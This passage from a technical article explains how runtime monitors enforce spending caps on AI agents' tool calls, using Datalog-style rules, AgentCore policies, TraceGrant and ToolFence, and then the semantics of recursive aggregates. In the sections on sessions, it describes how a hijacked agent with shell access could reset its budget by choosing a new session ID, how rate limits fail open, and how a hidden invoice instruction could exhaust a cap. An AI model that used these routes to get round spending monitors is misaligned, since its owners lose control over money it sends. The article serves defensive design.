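          eventResource: resource, input.amount: m } && tp(t)))) == s
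```

Each transfer stays in the sum until an approval follows it. If an approval comes at minute 5, A and B drop out of the sum, and the totals at C and D are $300 and $450. MonPoly allows negation in this position, but AWS's examples use only `formerly within` inside an aggregate, so an author should test whether AgentCore accepts the fragment.

According to AWS, AgentCore also limits a time window to 24 hours, a policy to three temporal operators, and a policy engine to 25 temporal policies. MonPoly's 30-day limit is therefore impossible in AgentCore. AWS lists `count` and `sum` as temporal operators, so a simple spending cap probably uses two of the three allowed operators, `sum` and `formerly within`. If so, a rule that combined an hourly count with a daily sum would need four, and the author would have to split it into two `forbid` rules.

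According to AWS's banking article, the basic price includes the first 100 temporal policies per engine, but the quota is 25, so it is safer to plan for 25. These limits apply to AgentCore, not to Dogwood itself. AWS has since released a Dogwood Local Engine and a set of agent sandboxes that also use the language.

### What the monitor has to store

A whole-run total needs only one number per group. When a transfer arrives, the monitor adds its amount and can discard the rest of the record. An exact sliding window needs more, because the monitor has to track when each amount leaves the window. At C, it needs to have recorded both that A and B total $800 and that $400 of this is nine minutes old.

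| Span | Stored for each group | When refusals end |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | one total | at the start of a new run |
| Fixed calendar window | one total and the current window | at the next boundary |
| Since the last X | one total | at the next X |
| Exact sliding window | time and amount of each event in the window | as old events leave the window |
| Sliding window with buckets | one total per bucket | as old buckets leave the window |

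For a count, the monitor can keep a short list of call times. To enforce "at most three an hour", it needs only the times of the last three calls. If the oldest of these was less than an hour ago, the pending call would be the fourth within an hour, so the monitor refuses it.

A sum has no such fixed number, but a similar shortcut works if amounts can't be negative. Once the newest events add up to more than the cap, the monitor can discard everything older, because the older events will leave the window first and the total will stay over the cap until they do. With a $1,000 cap and a minimum transfer of one dollar, the monitor never needs to store more than 1,001 events per group. However, once the total passes the cap, the monitor can no longer compute the exact total.

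Buckets use a fixed amount of memory but lose some accuracy. For a one-hour window, the monitor can keep one total for each minute. The window usually begins partway through a minute, so it overlaps 61 buckets, and the monitor has to count the oldest one fully or not at all. Counting it fully is the safe choice for a cap, but it can refuse calls that the cap allows. Suppose the monitor uses five-minute buckets for the nine-minute window on the running trace. At D, the window begins at minute 1, inside the bucket that holds both A and B. The monitor counts that bucket's whole $800, gets $1,250 instead of $850, and refuses D. One-minute buckets would have given the correct answer.

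General-purpose tools can need far more memory than a program written for one limit. According to Basin and colleagues, MonPoly's memory use grows polynomially with the length of the log in the worst case. In a case study with Google, the researchers still used it to check more than 26 billion events from two years by dividing the log into slices and monitoring each slice separately. However, they worked on stored logs, while an agent's monitor has to answer before each call. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's evaluation time can also depend on the length of the event log.

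The stored state also determines what happens after a refusal. With a whole-run cap, C brings the total attempted to $1,100 and the total never falls, so the monitor refuses every later transfer, even one for a dollar. With the closed nine-minute window, the monitor refuses C but allows D a minute later, though no one has checked what went wrong. The owner wants a permanent refusal if the agent has been hijacked, but it is a nuisance if the cause was harmless. An owner who wants to be able to lift the refusal can use a count since the last approval, which blocks transfers until a person approves again.

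Similarly, if a monitor crashes and loses its memory, a count over a one-hour window is correct again after an hour, but a whole-run total stays too low until somebody rebuilds it from the log.

### What counts as a run

How well a whole-run cap limits an agent depends on how the system defines a run. In AgentCore, the closest equivalent to a run is a session, and the application chooses its boundaries by sending a session ID with each request. A session has no maximum lifetime. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, it ends after 24 hours without activity, and nobody can close it earlier.

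AgentCore deletes events older than 24 hours even if the session is still open, so a cap on a session longer than that works as a 24-hour sliding window. AWS describes the banking agent's $60,000 cap as a limit per session and says that once the agent reaches it, the monitor denies all trades until a new session begins. Even with the rule's other faults corrected, the deletion would let an agent that stayed active for five days trade up to $300,000 in one session.

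The choice of session ID decides what a $1,000 cap covers:

| Session ID | What the cap covers |
|---|---|
| New for each request | one transfer |
| New for each task | one task, such as processing an order |
| New for each conversation | one conversation |
| Fixed for each user | all of that user's conversations in the last 24 hours |

AWS recommends a new session for each conversation in most cases and a fixed ID per user for daily budgets. Under the first option, users get a new allowance whenever they start a new conversation. In one of AWS's examples, a banking assistant makes three transfers for a user and the monitor refuses a fourth, for $50. The user could open another conversation and send the $50 there. Another example is titled "per-user budget enforcement", but its $100 limit also resets with each new session.

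A fixed ID per user closes this gap but makes that user's parallel conversations wait for each other, because AgentCore authorizes one request at a time in each session. An application can also add the date to the ID, as in `ana-2026-12-05`, so that the total restarts at zero each midnight. This produces the calendar window that Dogwood lacks, but a calendar window lets Ana's agent send $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after.

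Sessions can also end because an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, which makes AgentCore invalidate the engine's open sessions. According to AWS, the next request fails with an HTTP 409 error, and the client has to start a new session with an empty history. If this happens between B and C, the new session's totals are only $300 at C and $450 at D, so the monitor allows both and the agent sends $1,250 in total. Even an unrelated change, such as a new rule about file access, resets every user's budget. A company with daily budgets could make its policy changes when the budgets reset anyway.

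AWS gives conflicting accounts of what happens when a client sends no session ID. According to the banking article, AgentCore generates one. According to the documentation, it does not, and the request fails if the engine has a temporal policy. If AgentCore generated a new ID for each request, every total would start at zero and the cap would limit only single transfers. Two test transfers that together exceed the cap, both sent without an ID, would settle the question.

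### Who chooses the session

AWS warns that a per-session limit is "not a security control against a determined caller", because a caller who chooses the session ID can reset the count by choosing a new one. It recommends such limits to guide cooperative callers.

How serious this is depends on the caller. If a user's request passes through the gateway to an agent in AgentCore's runtime, the session ID travels inside a signed token. According to AWS, the agent's code never handles the ID, and nobody along the way can change it. A hijacked agent there can't reset its budget through its normal tool calls, but the user's application still can. So can a coding agent that has shell access and finds a valid access token, because it can call the gateway directly with an ID of its own. A company that wants a firm limit should have a component outside the agent set the ID and make sure the agent can't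 bypass that component.

AgentCore combines the session ID with the caller's verified identity, so one user can't use up another's budget by copying their ID. But on a gateway without authentication, all callers who send the same ID share one history. AWS describes temporal policies on such gateways as advisory only.

### Caps tied to the user

The alternative is to count by authenticated user across sessions. AgentCore does this with a separate feature, rate limits. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes limits that cover a user's consumption across every tool, model and agent behind a gateway. Classmethod's *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* shows how to apply a limit to each user separately with the `sub` claim, the field of a login token that identifies its holder. Starting a new session doesn't change that field,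 so it doesn't reset the count.

These limits have two weaknesses as spending caps. They apply to requests, tokens and simultaneous connections, not to amounts of money in a tool's arguments. They also fail open, which means that a request goes through if the rate-limit service is unavailable or the gateway can't determine the user, according to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*. AWS therefore advises against using them as the only security boundary.

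| | Temporal policy | Gateway rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Counts by | session and user | user, tool or other chosen fields |
| Can add up money | yes | no |
| A new session resets it | yes | no |
| If it can't identify the session or user | refuses the request, according to the documentation | allows the request |

Combining a rate limit with a maximum per transfer roughly caps the total amount sent. If a rule forbids single transfers above $100 and the rate limit allows ten per period, a user can't send more than $1,000 in that period while the limit is working. But the maximum also blocks a single $400 transfer, such as A.

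FORGE also verifies the user independently of the agent. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the agent's software passes on a credential, such as a login token or certificate, and the policy engine checks it before evaluating the rules, so a compromised agent can't switch to another user's budget by claiming a different name. But FORGE builds its event facts from the current session. To get a total across sessions, a policy could call an outside function that looks up the user's spending in a shared database.

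For a hard cap on money, that database is the best place to keep the total. It can hold one row per verified user and reserve each amount before the transfer goes out. Starting a new session or updating the policy then doesn't reset the total, and if the database is unavailable, the monitor can refuse the transfer.

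## Limits where refused calls do not use up the budget

In the running trace, transfer C never leaves the account, yet its $300 still counts toward the cap and helps to block D. Many owners would prefer a budget that counts only the transfers the monitor allowed. The two policies differ at D:

| Request | Amount | All attempts so far | Decision | Earlier allowed transfers plus this one | Decision |
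|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $400 | allow | $400 | allow |
| B | $400 | $800 | allow | $800 | allow |
| C | $300 | $1,100 | refuse | $1,100 | refuse |
| D | $150 | $1,250 | refuse | $950 | allow |

The second policy is harder to write because the rule that allows transfers has to add up the transfers it allowed earlier. To decide on D, for example, the monitor has to leave out C, which it refused because of a sum over A and B.

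### A rule that depends on its own results

In Soufflé's notation, the rule would be:

```
allowed(x) :- transfer(x, m, _),
              s = sum n : { before(y, x), allowed(y), transfer(y, n, _) },
              s + m <= 1000.
```

For each request `x`, the sum covers the allowed transfers before it, and the last line adds the amount of `x` itself. Soufflé rejects this rule because `allowed` is both the sum's input and the rule's conclusion, so it would need a layer number lower than its own. Krötzsch defines layers as numbers for relation names, so the check doesn't use `before(y, x)` and treats a sum over earlier requests like a sum over all requests.

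The rule nevertheless gives each request exactly one verdict. A is the first request, so its total is 400 and the rule allows it, whatever happens later. Because A is allowed, it counts toward B's total, which is 800. The verdicts on A and B determine the verdict on C, and those three determine the verdict on D. Each verdict depends only on earlier ones, so the same argument works for a trace of any length.

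This gives each fact its own layer, with `allowed("A")` in layer 1, `allowed("B")` in layer 2, and so on. Mantenoglou (2026), in *Efficient Temporal Datalog Materialisation for Composite Event Recognition*, defines both global and local stratification. Global stratification, the ordinary kind, sorts relation names into layers, while local stratification sorts individual facts. Either guarantees a single intended result, called the perfect model. These definitions are for negation, but the argument also applies to sums if an aggregate is treated as a negated condition, as it is in *Well-founded and Stable Semantics of Logic Programs with Aggregates*.

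Engines check names instead of facts because the name check is fast and always gives an answer. Mantenoglou notes that no algorithm can decide local stratification for every program. Whether the rule above is locally stratified depends on the data. If a faulty log contained `next("D", "A")`, A would come before itself, so its verdict would depend on itself. A checker would have to examine the recorded order before accepting the rule.

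LDL++, a database system based on rules and completed at UCLA in 2000, has a compromise called XY-stratification. As Arni, Ong and colleagues explain in *The Deductive Database System LDL++*, each relation in the loop has a step number, and a rule may refer only to the current step or the one before. The compiler marks relations from the current step as "new" and those from the previous step as "old", drops the step numbers, and applies the ordinary check. With one request per step, the cap becomes:

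```
newAllowed(y, n) :- oldAllowed(y, n).
newAllowed(x, m) :- pending(x), transfer(x, m, _),
                    s = sum n : { oldAllowed(y, n) }, s + m <= 1000.
```

The first rule carries earlier transfers forward. The sum uses only `oldAllowed`, so `newAllowed` can be in a higher layer and the program passes.

### Two transfers at the same moment

Suppose transfers E and F, each for $600, arrive together with all $1,000 still available, so only one fits. If the author replaces `before(y, x)` with `y != x`, each verdict depends on the other. The engine can satisfy the rule by allowing either transfer and refusing the other, because the two together would total $1,200. An engine that decided both at once would alternate between allowing both and allowing neither, as with the underage and adult rules. Researchers disagree about what such rules should mean, as Liu and Stoller (2020) show in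 *Recursive Rules with Aggregation*.

The same change also causes a problem in the running trace, where no two requests are simultaneous. Three sets of allowed transfers satisfy the altered rule: A, B and D; A, C and D; or B, C and D. Each of the last two leaves out a transfer that the monitor has already let through.

Comparing timestamps can cause a different error. If "earlier" means a smaller minute, neither E nor F is earlier than the other. Both sums are 0, the rule allows both transfers, and the agent sends $1,200. The rule still has exactly one answer, but that answer allows a total above the cap.

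The budget therefore needs a total order, which puts one of any two requests before the other. The monitor can create one by numbering requests as they arrive. It doesn't matter much whether E or F gets the lower number, but the monitor has to record which one did. Otherwise, someone who later reruns the log might find that the rules allow F, when the money actually went to E's recipient.

### Recording each verdict

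The simplest way to write an allowed-only budget is to have the monitor save each approval as a fact, here called `granted`:

```
spent(s) :- s = sum n : { granted(y), transfer(y, n, _) }.
allow(x) :- pending(x), transfer(x, m, _), spent(s), s + m <= 1000.
```

Soufflé accepts this because `granted` is a recorded relation and `allow` is a derived one. When A is pending, `spent` is 0 and Soufflé derives `allow("A")`. The monitor then writes `granted("A")` to the log and releases the transfer. When D is pending, the log contains approvals for A and B only, so `spent` is 800 and D passes with a total of 950. Each verdict still depends on earlier ones, but only through the log, so no single evaluation contains a loop.

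Dedalus is a version of Datalog in which every fact has a timestamp. According to *Declarative Programming for Microcontrollers* (2019), a Dedalus rule that draws a conclusion for the next time step may use negation freely, but rules within one time step must be arranged in the usual layers.

The monitor has to save the approval before it releases the call or decides on another one. If it released the call first and then crashed, the money would be gone and the log would not show it. Saving first is safer, but a crash can still leave an approval in the log for a transfer that never happened, and that approval counts against the budget until somebody corrects the log.

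AgentCore's history is close to a record of verdicts. According to AWS, refused calls leave no response events, so a rule can sum the responses and add the pending amount, which gives $950 at D. But this sum misses transfers still in progress. Subtracting the errors from the requests would include them, and it also gives $950 at D (1,250 − 300) if refused calls leave request events. But such a rule would probably exceed AgentCore's limit on temporal operators.

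### A running total without an aggregate

The second method needs no saved verdicts. It adapts the recursive running total shown earlier so that refused requests add nothing, and it begins from an artificial event called `start`:

```
next("start", "A").
state("start", 0).
state(x, s + m) :- next(w, x), state(w, s), transfer(x, m, _), s + m <= 1000.
state(x, s)     :- next(w, x), state(w, s), transfer(x, m, _), s + m > 1000.
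allowed(x)      :- next(w, x), state(w, s), transfer(x, m, _), s + m <= 1000.
```

If the transfer fits, the first `state` rule adds its amount. If it doesn't, the second copies the old total unchanged. On the running trace, the states are:

| After | Calculation | State |
|---|---|---|
| start | | 0 |
| A | 0 + 400 = 400, which fits | 400 |
| B | 400 + 400 = 800, which fits | 800 |
| C | 800 + 300 = 1,100, which does not fit | 800 |
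| D | 800 + 150 = 950, which fits | 950 |

Soufflé accepts these rules even though `state` refers to itself, because they contain no negation or aggregate. The condition `s + m > 1000` compares two known numbers, so the engine doesn't have to wait for a relation to be complete.

The recursion stops even though it uses addition, because each request has one predecessor and so gets one state. A trace of n requests produces n + 1 states. The cap is a second safeguard. If amounts are nonnegative whole dollars, every state is between 0 and 1,000, so even a faulty log in which D leads back to A could produce only finitely many facts. The results would still be wrong, because A would have both 400 and 950 as its state. If refunds appeared as negative amounts, a loop in the log could lower the total without limit, and the cap would no longer ensure that the recursion stops.

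The method requires a total order. If E and F both directly followed `start`, each would begin from a state of 0 and the rules would allow both. Arni and colleagues use a similar chain to count a set's elements, adding one at each link. They point out that without such an order, Datalog with stratified negation cannot determine whether a set has an odd number of elements.

The order of calls changes which ones pass under a budget that counts only allowed calls, whereas counting a set gives the same result in any order. If C had arrived first, the monitor would have allowed C and A, refused B because it would have brought the total to $1,100, and allowed D, for a final total of $850 instead of $950.

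### A budget stored as state

The third method stores the remaining budget and subtracts each approved amount from it. For the running trace, the balance would go from $1,000 to $600 after A and $200 after B, stay at $200 when the monitor refuses C, and fall to $50 after D. The rules only have to compare the pending amount with the balance.

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a security system for agents that does not count refused calls against the budget. Before the agent reads any outside content, TraceGrant turns the user's request into a contract that states which calls the task needs and how many of each. A ledger records how many of each remain. When TraceGrant allows a call, it issues a certificate for that exact tool and those exact arguments, and sending the call uses up the certificate. A refused call gets no certificate. A retry needs a new one and must fit within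 the remaining budget.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) models the budget as a coloured Petri net. A Petri net is a diagram of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them, and in a coloured one each token carries data. Here a token represents permission for a certain kind of call, with one counter for free uses and another for reserved uses. The transition that sends the call can occur only if the arguments match and at least one use is free. ToolFence checks this and reserves the use in one step, before the call goes out, so a refused call leaves both counters unchanged. As with the reserved amounts described earlier, a reserved use becomes free again only if ToolFence can verify that the call had no effect.

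Both systems count calls rather than dollars. ToolFence can limit spending in simple cases because a token can specify the amount, such as one payment of $100. A cap on the total of varying amounts would need a counter that falls by the amount of each transfer.

Tests of both systems suggest that the counters work. Liao and colleagues submitted 82 prohibited calls directly to TraceGrant, some of which repeated an action beyond its allowance. TraceGrant refused all 82, but with its checks on individual calls switched off, it let every repeat through. In a test with 285 unauthorized calls, ToolFence's other checks let 118 through, and adding the budget reduced this to five. Li and colleagues deliberately included reuse of spent permissions in that test, so the results show that the counter catches repeats but don't measure how often agents attempt them.

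### Replay, recovery and audit

The three methods give the same verdicts on the running trace. They differ when somebody reruns the log, restores a crashed monitor or has to explain a decision:

| | Recorded verdicts | Running total | Stored budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay from the log | repeats the original verdicts | works out every verdict again | needs a log of every change to the balance |
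| Recovery after a crash | add up the approved transfers | rerun the rules over all requests | read the saved balance |
| What an auditor can see | what the monitor decided | how each verdict follows from the rules | how much is left |

The running total is the most convenient for testing a different limit. With a cap of $1,100, it would allow C and refuse D. This result assumes the same four requests, though an agent whose $300 transfer succeeded might never have sent D.

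Recalculating verdicts is dangerous in a live monitor because a rule change also changes the verdicts on past calls. Suppose the owner lowers the cap to $600 just after B. The running total now refuses B, since A and B together come to $800, and its state stays at 400. It then refuses C at $700 and allows D at $550. But the agent had already sent B's money, so it has now sent $950. Recorded verdicts avoid this because `granted("B")` stays in the log. A stored budget also avoids it if the owner calculates the new balance from what the agent has actually spent.

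Missing data also affects the methods differently. If the log loses the approval of B, the recorded verdicts add up to only $400 when C arrives, and the monitor allows C at $700. If the running total loses B's `transfer` fact, it has no state for B and therefore none for C or D. It derives no further approvals, so it can't cause overspending, but the monitor refuses everything until somebody repairs the log.

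A system that stores the remaining budget can recover quickly because it can make its next decision without the log. But if the database fails after D and the owner restores a backup from before B, the balance returns to $600 although only $50 is left. ToolFence stores its budgets and reservations in a transactional ledger, which prevents half-finished updates but doesn't detect that a whole backup is out of date.

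A $50 balance is of little use to an auditor without the history behind it. TraceGrant helps by including the budget's state in each certificate, but refused calls have no certificate, so the monitor has to log them separately. ToolFence records its denials for this purpose.

When the budget is real money, it makes sense to combine the methods. The monitor can decide from a stored balance and log each verdict with the balance before and after. An auditor can then apply the running-total rules to the log and compare the results with the logged amounts. If they differ, an event may be missing, the cap may have changed, or the monitor may have made an error.

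### Whether refused attempts should count

Both policies keep the money sent within $1,000, but counting attempts also restrains an agent that keeps trying. Under an allowed-only budget, an agent could follow A and B with requests for $300, $250, and $200, in that order, and the third would use up the balance exactly. If attempts count, the monitor refuses all three, which helps if someone has hijacked the agent.

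If refused calls count toward the cap, one bad request can block every valid request after it. Suppose the agent enters $40,000 instead of $400 in its first transfer. The monitor refuses the transfer but still counts it, which puts the total over the cap, so no later payment can pass in that run. An attacker could cause this deliberately by hiding an instruction in an invoice. The attacker would gain no money but could stop the company from paying its suppliers.

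Counting attempts also penalises an agent for correcting its mistakes, even though TraceGrant and ToolFence both encourage such corrections. When a call lacks evidence for one of its arguments, TraceGrant reports what is missing so that the agent can try again. In 20 test cases that required a legitimate correction or retry, the success rate was 80%. If every refused attempt counted against the budget, some of those corrections could fail because too little of it was left.

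For most spending caps, the better policy is to count only allowed transfers and to limit refusals separately. With recorded verdicts, this takes one more rule and one more condition, assuming the monitor also saves each refusal as a `refused` fact:

```
tooManyRefusals() :- c = count : { refused(_) }, c >= 3.
allow(x) :- pending(x), transfer(x, m, _), spent(s), s + m <= 1000,
            !tooManyRefusals().
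```

After A and B, an agent that tries $300, $290 and $280 gets three refusals and then can't send even $50. The mistaken $40,000 transfer counts as one refusal, so the agent can correct it and continue. Counting refusals since the last approval would let a person lift the block after reviewing the run.

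## Counts and sums inside recursive rules

A budget that counts only allowed transfers depends on its own earlier results, but the calculation isn't circular because the requests come in order. Some conclusions have no such order. The standard example is company control, where one company controls another if it and the companies it controls together hold more than half of the other's shares. If Apex owns 60% of Birch and 30% of Cedar, and Birch owns 25% of Cedar, then Apex controls Birch directly and controls Cedar with a combined 55%. The sum for Cedar can't be computed until it is known who controls Birch. If Cedar also owns shares in Birch, then who controls Birch may in turn depend on who controls Cedar.

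```
held(x, x, z, p) :- owns(x, z, p).
held(x, y, z, p) :- controls(x, y), owns(y, z, p).
controls(x, z)   :- company(x), company(z),
                    sum p : { held(x, y, z, p) } > 50.
```

`held(x, y, z, p)` means that x holds p percent of z through y, and keeping y stops equal stakes from merging. The rules use Soufflé's notation, but Soufflé rejects them because the sum depends on `controls`.

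### Following money through a trace

A monitor needs the same kind of rule to follow suspicious money. FORGE's mark of untrusted origin passes along every link, however weak. Applied to payments, that would mark a shop because a suspect once bought coffee there. A threshold is more useful. Suppose an account is exposed if it receives more than $500 in total from exposed accounts, and S is already known to be exposed:

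| Transfer | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A | $600 |
| 2 | S | B | $300 |
| 3 | A | B | $250 |
| 4 | A | C | $200 |
| 5 | B | C | $350 |

```
exposed("S").
exposed(y) :- account(y),
              sum m : { exposed(x), paid(i, x, y, m) } > 500.
```

The variable `i` is the transfer number. In each sweep, the engine adds up what every account received from the accounts exposed so far:

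| Sweep | A's total | B's total | C's total | Newly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $300 | $0 | A |
| 2 | $600 | $550 | $200 | B |
| 3 | $600 | $550 | $550 | C |
| 4 | $600 | $550 | $550 | none |

S alone did not send B enough to expose it, and C received nothing from S. Sorting the transfers by time would not remove the recursion, because a payment counts even if the rules derive only later that its sender is exposed. Accounts can also pay each other in a loop.

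### When a new fact can undo a conclusion

Ordinary Datalog evaluation only adds facts, so it is safe for these rules if a newly exposed account can never make a satisfied condition false. If no amounts are negative, a total that has passed $500 stays above $500, so "more than $500" is safe. The condition "less than $500" is unsafe because B satisfies it in the first sweep and fails it in the second.

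Pelov and colleagues, in *Well-founded and Stable Semantics of Logic Programs with Aggregates*, give the general rule. If an aggregate can only rise as its set grows, then testing whether it is above a limit is monotone. Testing whether it is below a limit is anti-monotone, which means that new facts can make the test false but never true. For common conditions this gives:

| Condition | Safe in recursion? | What could make it false |
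|---|---|---|
| count above a limit | yes | |
| count below a limit | no | one more event |
| sum above a limit, no negative amounts | yes | |
| sum below a limit, no negative amounts | no | one more payment |
| sum above a limit, some negative amounts | no | a refund |
| largest amount above a limit | yes | |
| largest amount below a limit | no | one large payment |
| smallest amount below a limit | yes | |
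| smallest amount above a limit | no | one small payment |
| count or sum equal to a number | no | one more event |
| average above a limit | no | one small payment |

The limit can come from a table, provided that the recursion doesn't change it. For example, a rule could mark an account as exposed if more than half its income comes from exposed accounts, because its total income depends only on recorded facts. This rule is monotone within one evaluation but not between evaluations, since a deposit from an unexposed account at minute 9 raises the total income and can clear an account that was exposed at minute 8.

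### How a refund breaks the rule

Suppose S sends A $600 and B $520, and A's only transfer to B is a refund, recorded as −$100. In the first sweep, the engine marks both A and B as exposed. In the second, it also counts A's refund, and B's total falls to $420. The engine must then withdraw its conclusion about B and anything it derived from it. An engine that only adds facts leaves B exposed, but if it had decided A before looking at B, it would have counted the refund from the start and never marked B as exposed. Whether the monitor blocks payments to B then depends on the order of evaluation.

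This case still has a sensible answer because A's status doesn't depend on B. An engine can settle A first and then find that B is not exposed. But if the $600 comes to A from B instead of from S, no assignment satisfies the rule in both directions. If B is exposed, so is A, and A's refund brings B down to $420, so B should not be exposed. If B is not exposed, neither is A, so the refund doesn't count and B's $520 exposes it. An engine that recalculated everything in each sweep would alternate forever.

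The remedy is to add up all payments and refunds from one account to another in a lower layer, before the recursion starts, so that the recursive rule uses a single net amount for each pair. If S sends B $520 and the trace records a $100 refund for the same pair, the net amount is $420 and B never becomes exposed. A pair can still have a negative net amount, as A and B do in the example. Treating that amount as zero is the cautious choice because it keeps B's total at $520 and leaves B exposed.

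### Ross and Sagiv's minimal model

The exposure rule compares the sum with $500 in the same condition, so the total itself never becomes a fact. An auditor would probably want it as one:

```
inflow(y, t) :- account(y), t = sum m : { exposed(x), paid(i, x, y, m) }.
exposed(y)   :- inflow(y, t), t > 500.
```

These rules derive `inflow("B", 300)` in the first sweep and `inflow("B", 550)` in the second. The first fact is now wrong, so the set of facts has not simply grown. Rules like these are therefore not monotone in the usual sense, although the inflow amount only increases.

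In *Monotonic Aggregation in Deductive Databases*, first published in 1992, Ross and Sagiv solve this by changing what "grow" means. They treat the last argument of `inflow` as a value that may rise, and they allow each account only one value at a time. A database state I is at most as large as a state J, written I ⊑ J, if every fact in I has a counterpart in J with the same other arguments and a value at least as high. Replacing an account's value of 300 with 550 therefore counts as growth.

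The values have to form a complete lattice, which is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The nonnegative numbers form one only if infinity is included, because the set {1, 2, 3, ...} has no finite upper bound. The order can also be reversed, so that in a rule that looks for the cheapest route, a lower cost counts as growth.

Let T(I) be the result of one sweep over I. The monotonicity condition is

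if I ⊑ J, then T(I) ⊑ T(J).

Under this condition, T has a least fixpoint by a theorem of Tarski's. Ross and Sagiv show that this fixpoint is also the least model of the rules, the smallest state that satisfies them all. For the trace, this model contains totals of 600 for A and 550 each for B and C.

The word "least" matters when conclusions could support each other. Suppose S sends A and B $300 each, and A and B send each other $600. If A were exposed, B's total would be $900, and vice versa. The rule is satisfied whether both are exposed or neither is. The least model exposes neither, because no chain of conclusions starting from S reaches them. Ross and Sagiv discuss the same situation for a company that owns 30% of each of two others, which own 60% of each other. In their semantics, the first company controls neither of the others.

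Without monotonicity, there may be no least model. In one of their examples, p and q each hold for b. One rule adds p for a if q holds for exactly one thing, and another adds q for a if p holds for exactly one thing. Adding either fact raises the count in the other rule to two, so that rule no longer applies. This leaves two minimal models and no reason to prefer one.

An engine can't test the monotonicity condition on every possible state, so Ross and Sagiv give conditions it can check from the text of the rules. Roughly, each aggregate that reads a relation from the recursion must be monotone, and each calculated value in a conclusion must rise or stay the same when the values it is calculated from rise. Ross and Sagiv make an exception for aggregates such as the average, which are monotone only if the number of values is fixed. Suppose an account's risk score is the average of its senders'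 scores. If the engine starts every sender at 0, raising one score can only raise the average, but if scores appear one by one, a late score of 0.1 can lower an average that had already passed a limit.

An engine may never reach a program's least model, even when one exists. Ross and Sagiv give an example in which `b` is 1 and a rule sets `a` to half the sum of all values, including `a` itself. Successive sweeps set `a` to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, but no finite number of sweeps produces its value in the least model, which is exactly 1. If an account's score were computed this way, a rule that blocked the account when the score reached 1 would never take effect. Thresholds on sums of recorded payments don't have this problem, because a finite trace has only finitely many possible totals.

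### Deriving every value up to the total

Zaniolo, Yang and colleagues (2017) write in *Fixpoint Semantics and Optimization of Recursive Datalog Programs with Aggregates* that Ross and Sagiv's approach is hard to apply in practice, because different aggregates need different lattices and a compiler can't easily work out the right ones. They regard this as one reason query languages didn't adopt monotone aggregates for the next twenty years.

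In 2013, Mazuran, Serra and Zaniolo proposed versions of count and sum that need no special lattice. Their monotonic count returns every whole number from 1 to the size of the set, so a set of four events gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their monotonic sum does the same for positive amounts by treating an amount of 300 as 300 units and counting them. In the trace, B's totals after the first sweep are 1 through 300. The second sweep adds 301 through 550 and removes nothing. B becomes exposed because some of its totals are above 500.

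A fact such as `inflow("B", 300)` now means that B received at least $300 from exposed accounts, which remains true when the total reaches $550. Mazuran and colleagues proved that the monotonic count can be rewritten as plain rules without aggregates, so Datalog's usual guarantees apply.

The monotonic sum needs 1,700 facts for the three accounts in the trace, where three would do, or 170,000 if the tool records cents. Zaniolo and colleagues therefore see it as a basis for compiler analysis and don't want programmers to use it directly. They would have the engine keep only the largest value for each account, which is the ordinary sum.

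### When ordinary aggregates may take their place

Discarding the smaller values during recursion is correct only if the engine would never have needed them. Zaniolo and colleagues call the required property premappability. Let γ be the operation that keeps the largest value in each group. It is premappable if, for every set of facts I,

γ(T(I)) = γ(T(γ(I))).

In words, it makes no difference whether the engine discards smaller values only after a sweep or both before and after it. If the property holds and the original computation reaches a fixpoint in finitely many sweeps, discarding early gives the same final result as discarding once at the end. The conditions for the four common aggregates are:

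| Aggregate | When it may appear in recursion |
|---|---|
| max | raising a value in the conditions never blocks the rule or lowers the value in its conclusion |
| min | lowering a value in the conditions never blocks the rule or raises the value in its conclusion |
| count | the rules meet the condition for max |
| sum | the rules meet the condition for max, and all amounts are positive |

The exposure rules pass because raising an account's inflow from 501 to 550 leaves it exposed, and the amounts it sends to others come from the trace and do not change.

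An upper limit inside the recursion can break the condition for max. Suppose rules search for the most expensive sequence of tool calls that reaches a given step for at most $1,000. Two sequences reach step X, one costing $900 and the other $700, and the call from X to Y costs $150. The cheaper sequence can continue to Y for a total of $850. An engine that kept only the $900 sequence at X would discard the $1,050 total and report that no sequence reaches Y within the limit. Searching for the cheapest sequence under the same limit is safe, because the engine keeps the $700 sequence. Zaniolo and colleagues point out this conflict for path lengths, where the limit and the maximum are each premappable alone but not together.

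They propose that the compiler check these conditions. If it can't confirm them, for example because no rule states that amounts are positive, it issues a "stern warning" but lets the user go ahead, with an optional runtime check. That suits data analysis, where someone can inspect a strange result. In a monitor, a bad amount could change a decision before anyone reads the warning, so it is safer to reject the rules until their author adds the condition `m > 0`.

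### DeALS and BigDatalog

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, built these ideas into DeALS, a Datalog system, and BigDatalog, which runs on the Apache Spark distributed computing platform. Their published measurements are dated and a poor guide to current engines. In 2017, Zaniolo and colleagues used DeALS to find shortest paths in four ways. On graphs without loops, the version that listed all paths before taking the minimum was 7 to 177 times slower than the next slowest. On graphs with loops, it never finished, because paths can go round a loop indefinitely, and it ran out of memory on a 256 GB machine.

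The version with the minimum inside the recursion handled both kinds of graph and ran about two to three times faster than a program that numbered its steps in the style of LDL++. The team also reported that in 2016 BigDatalog had outperformed applications written in GraphX, Spark's own graph library. None of these tests measured a sum with a threshold or a decision made while an agent waits, so they support using aggregates in recursion more for large graphs than for monitors.

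Zaniolo, Das and colleagues (2019), in *Monotonic Properties of Completed Aggregates in Recursive Queries*, add a case in which even a final sum is safe. A running sum changes with each new item, but if the number of items is known in advance, the engine can wait for the last one before releasing the total. Their example predicts how a population moves between cities from year to year. The number of routes into a city is fixed, so each year's sum is complete after a known number of additions. A risk score calculated in numbered rounds from a fixed list of senders would work the same way. The exposure rule can't use this method, because the number of exposed senders is what the rule computes.

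### Limit Datalog

A language can also make keeping only the largest value part of its semantics, so the compiler doesn't have to justify it. *Limit Datalog*, by Cuenca Grau, Horrocks and colleagues, takes this approach. It starts from Datalog with whole-number arithmetic, where no procedure can decide in general whether a fact follows from the rules. In limit Datalog, the programmer must declare every derived relation that contains a number as a maximum or a minimum. If `inflow` is a maximum relation, a value of 550 means "at least 550", and all lower values follow. The engine stores one number for each group, or ∞ if the value grows without bound.

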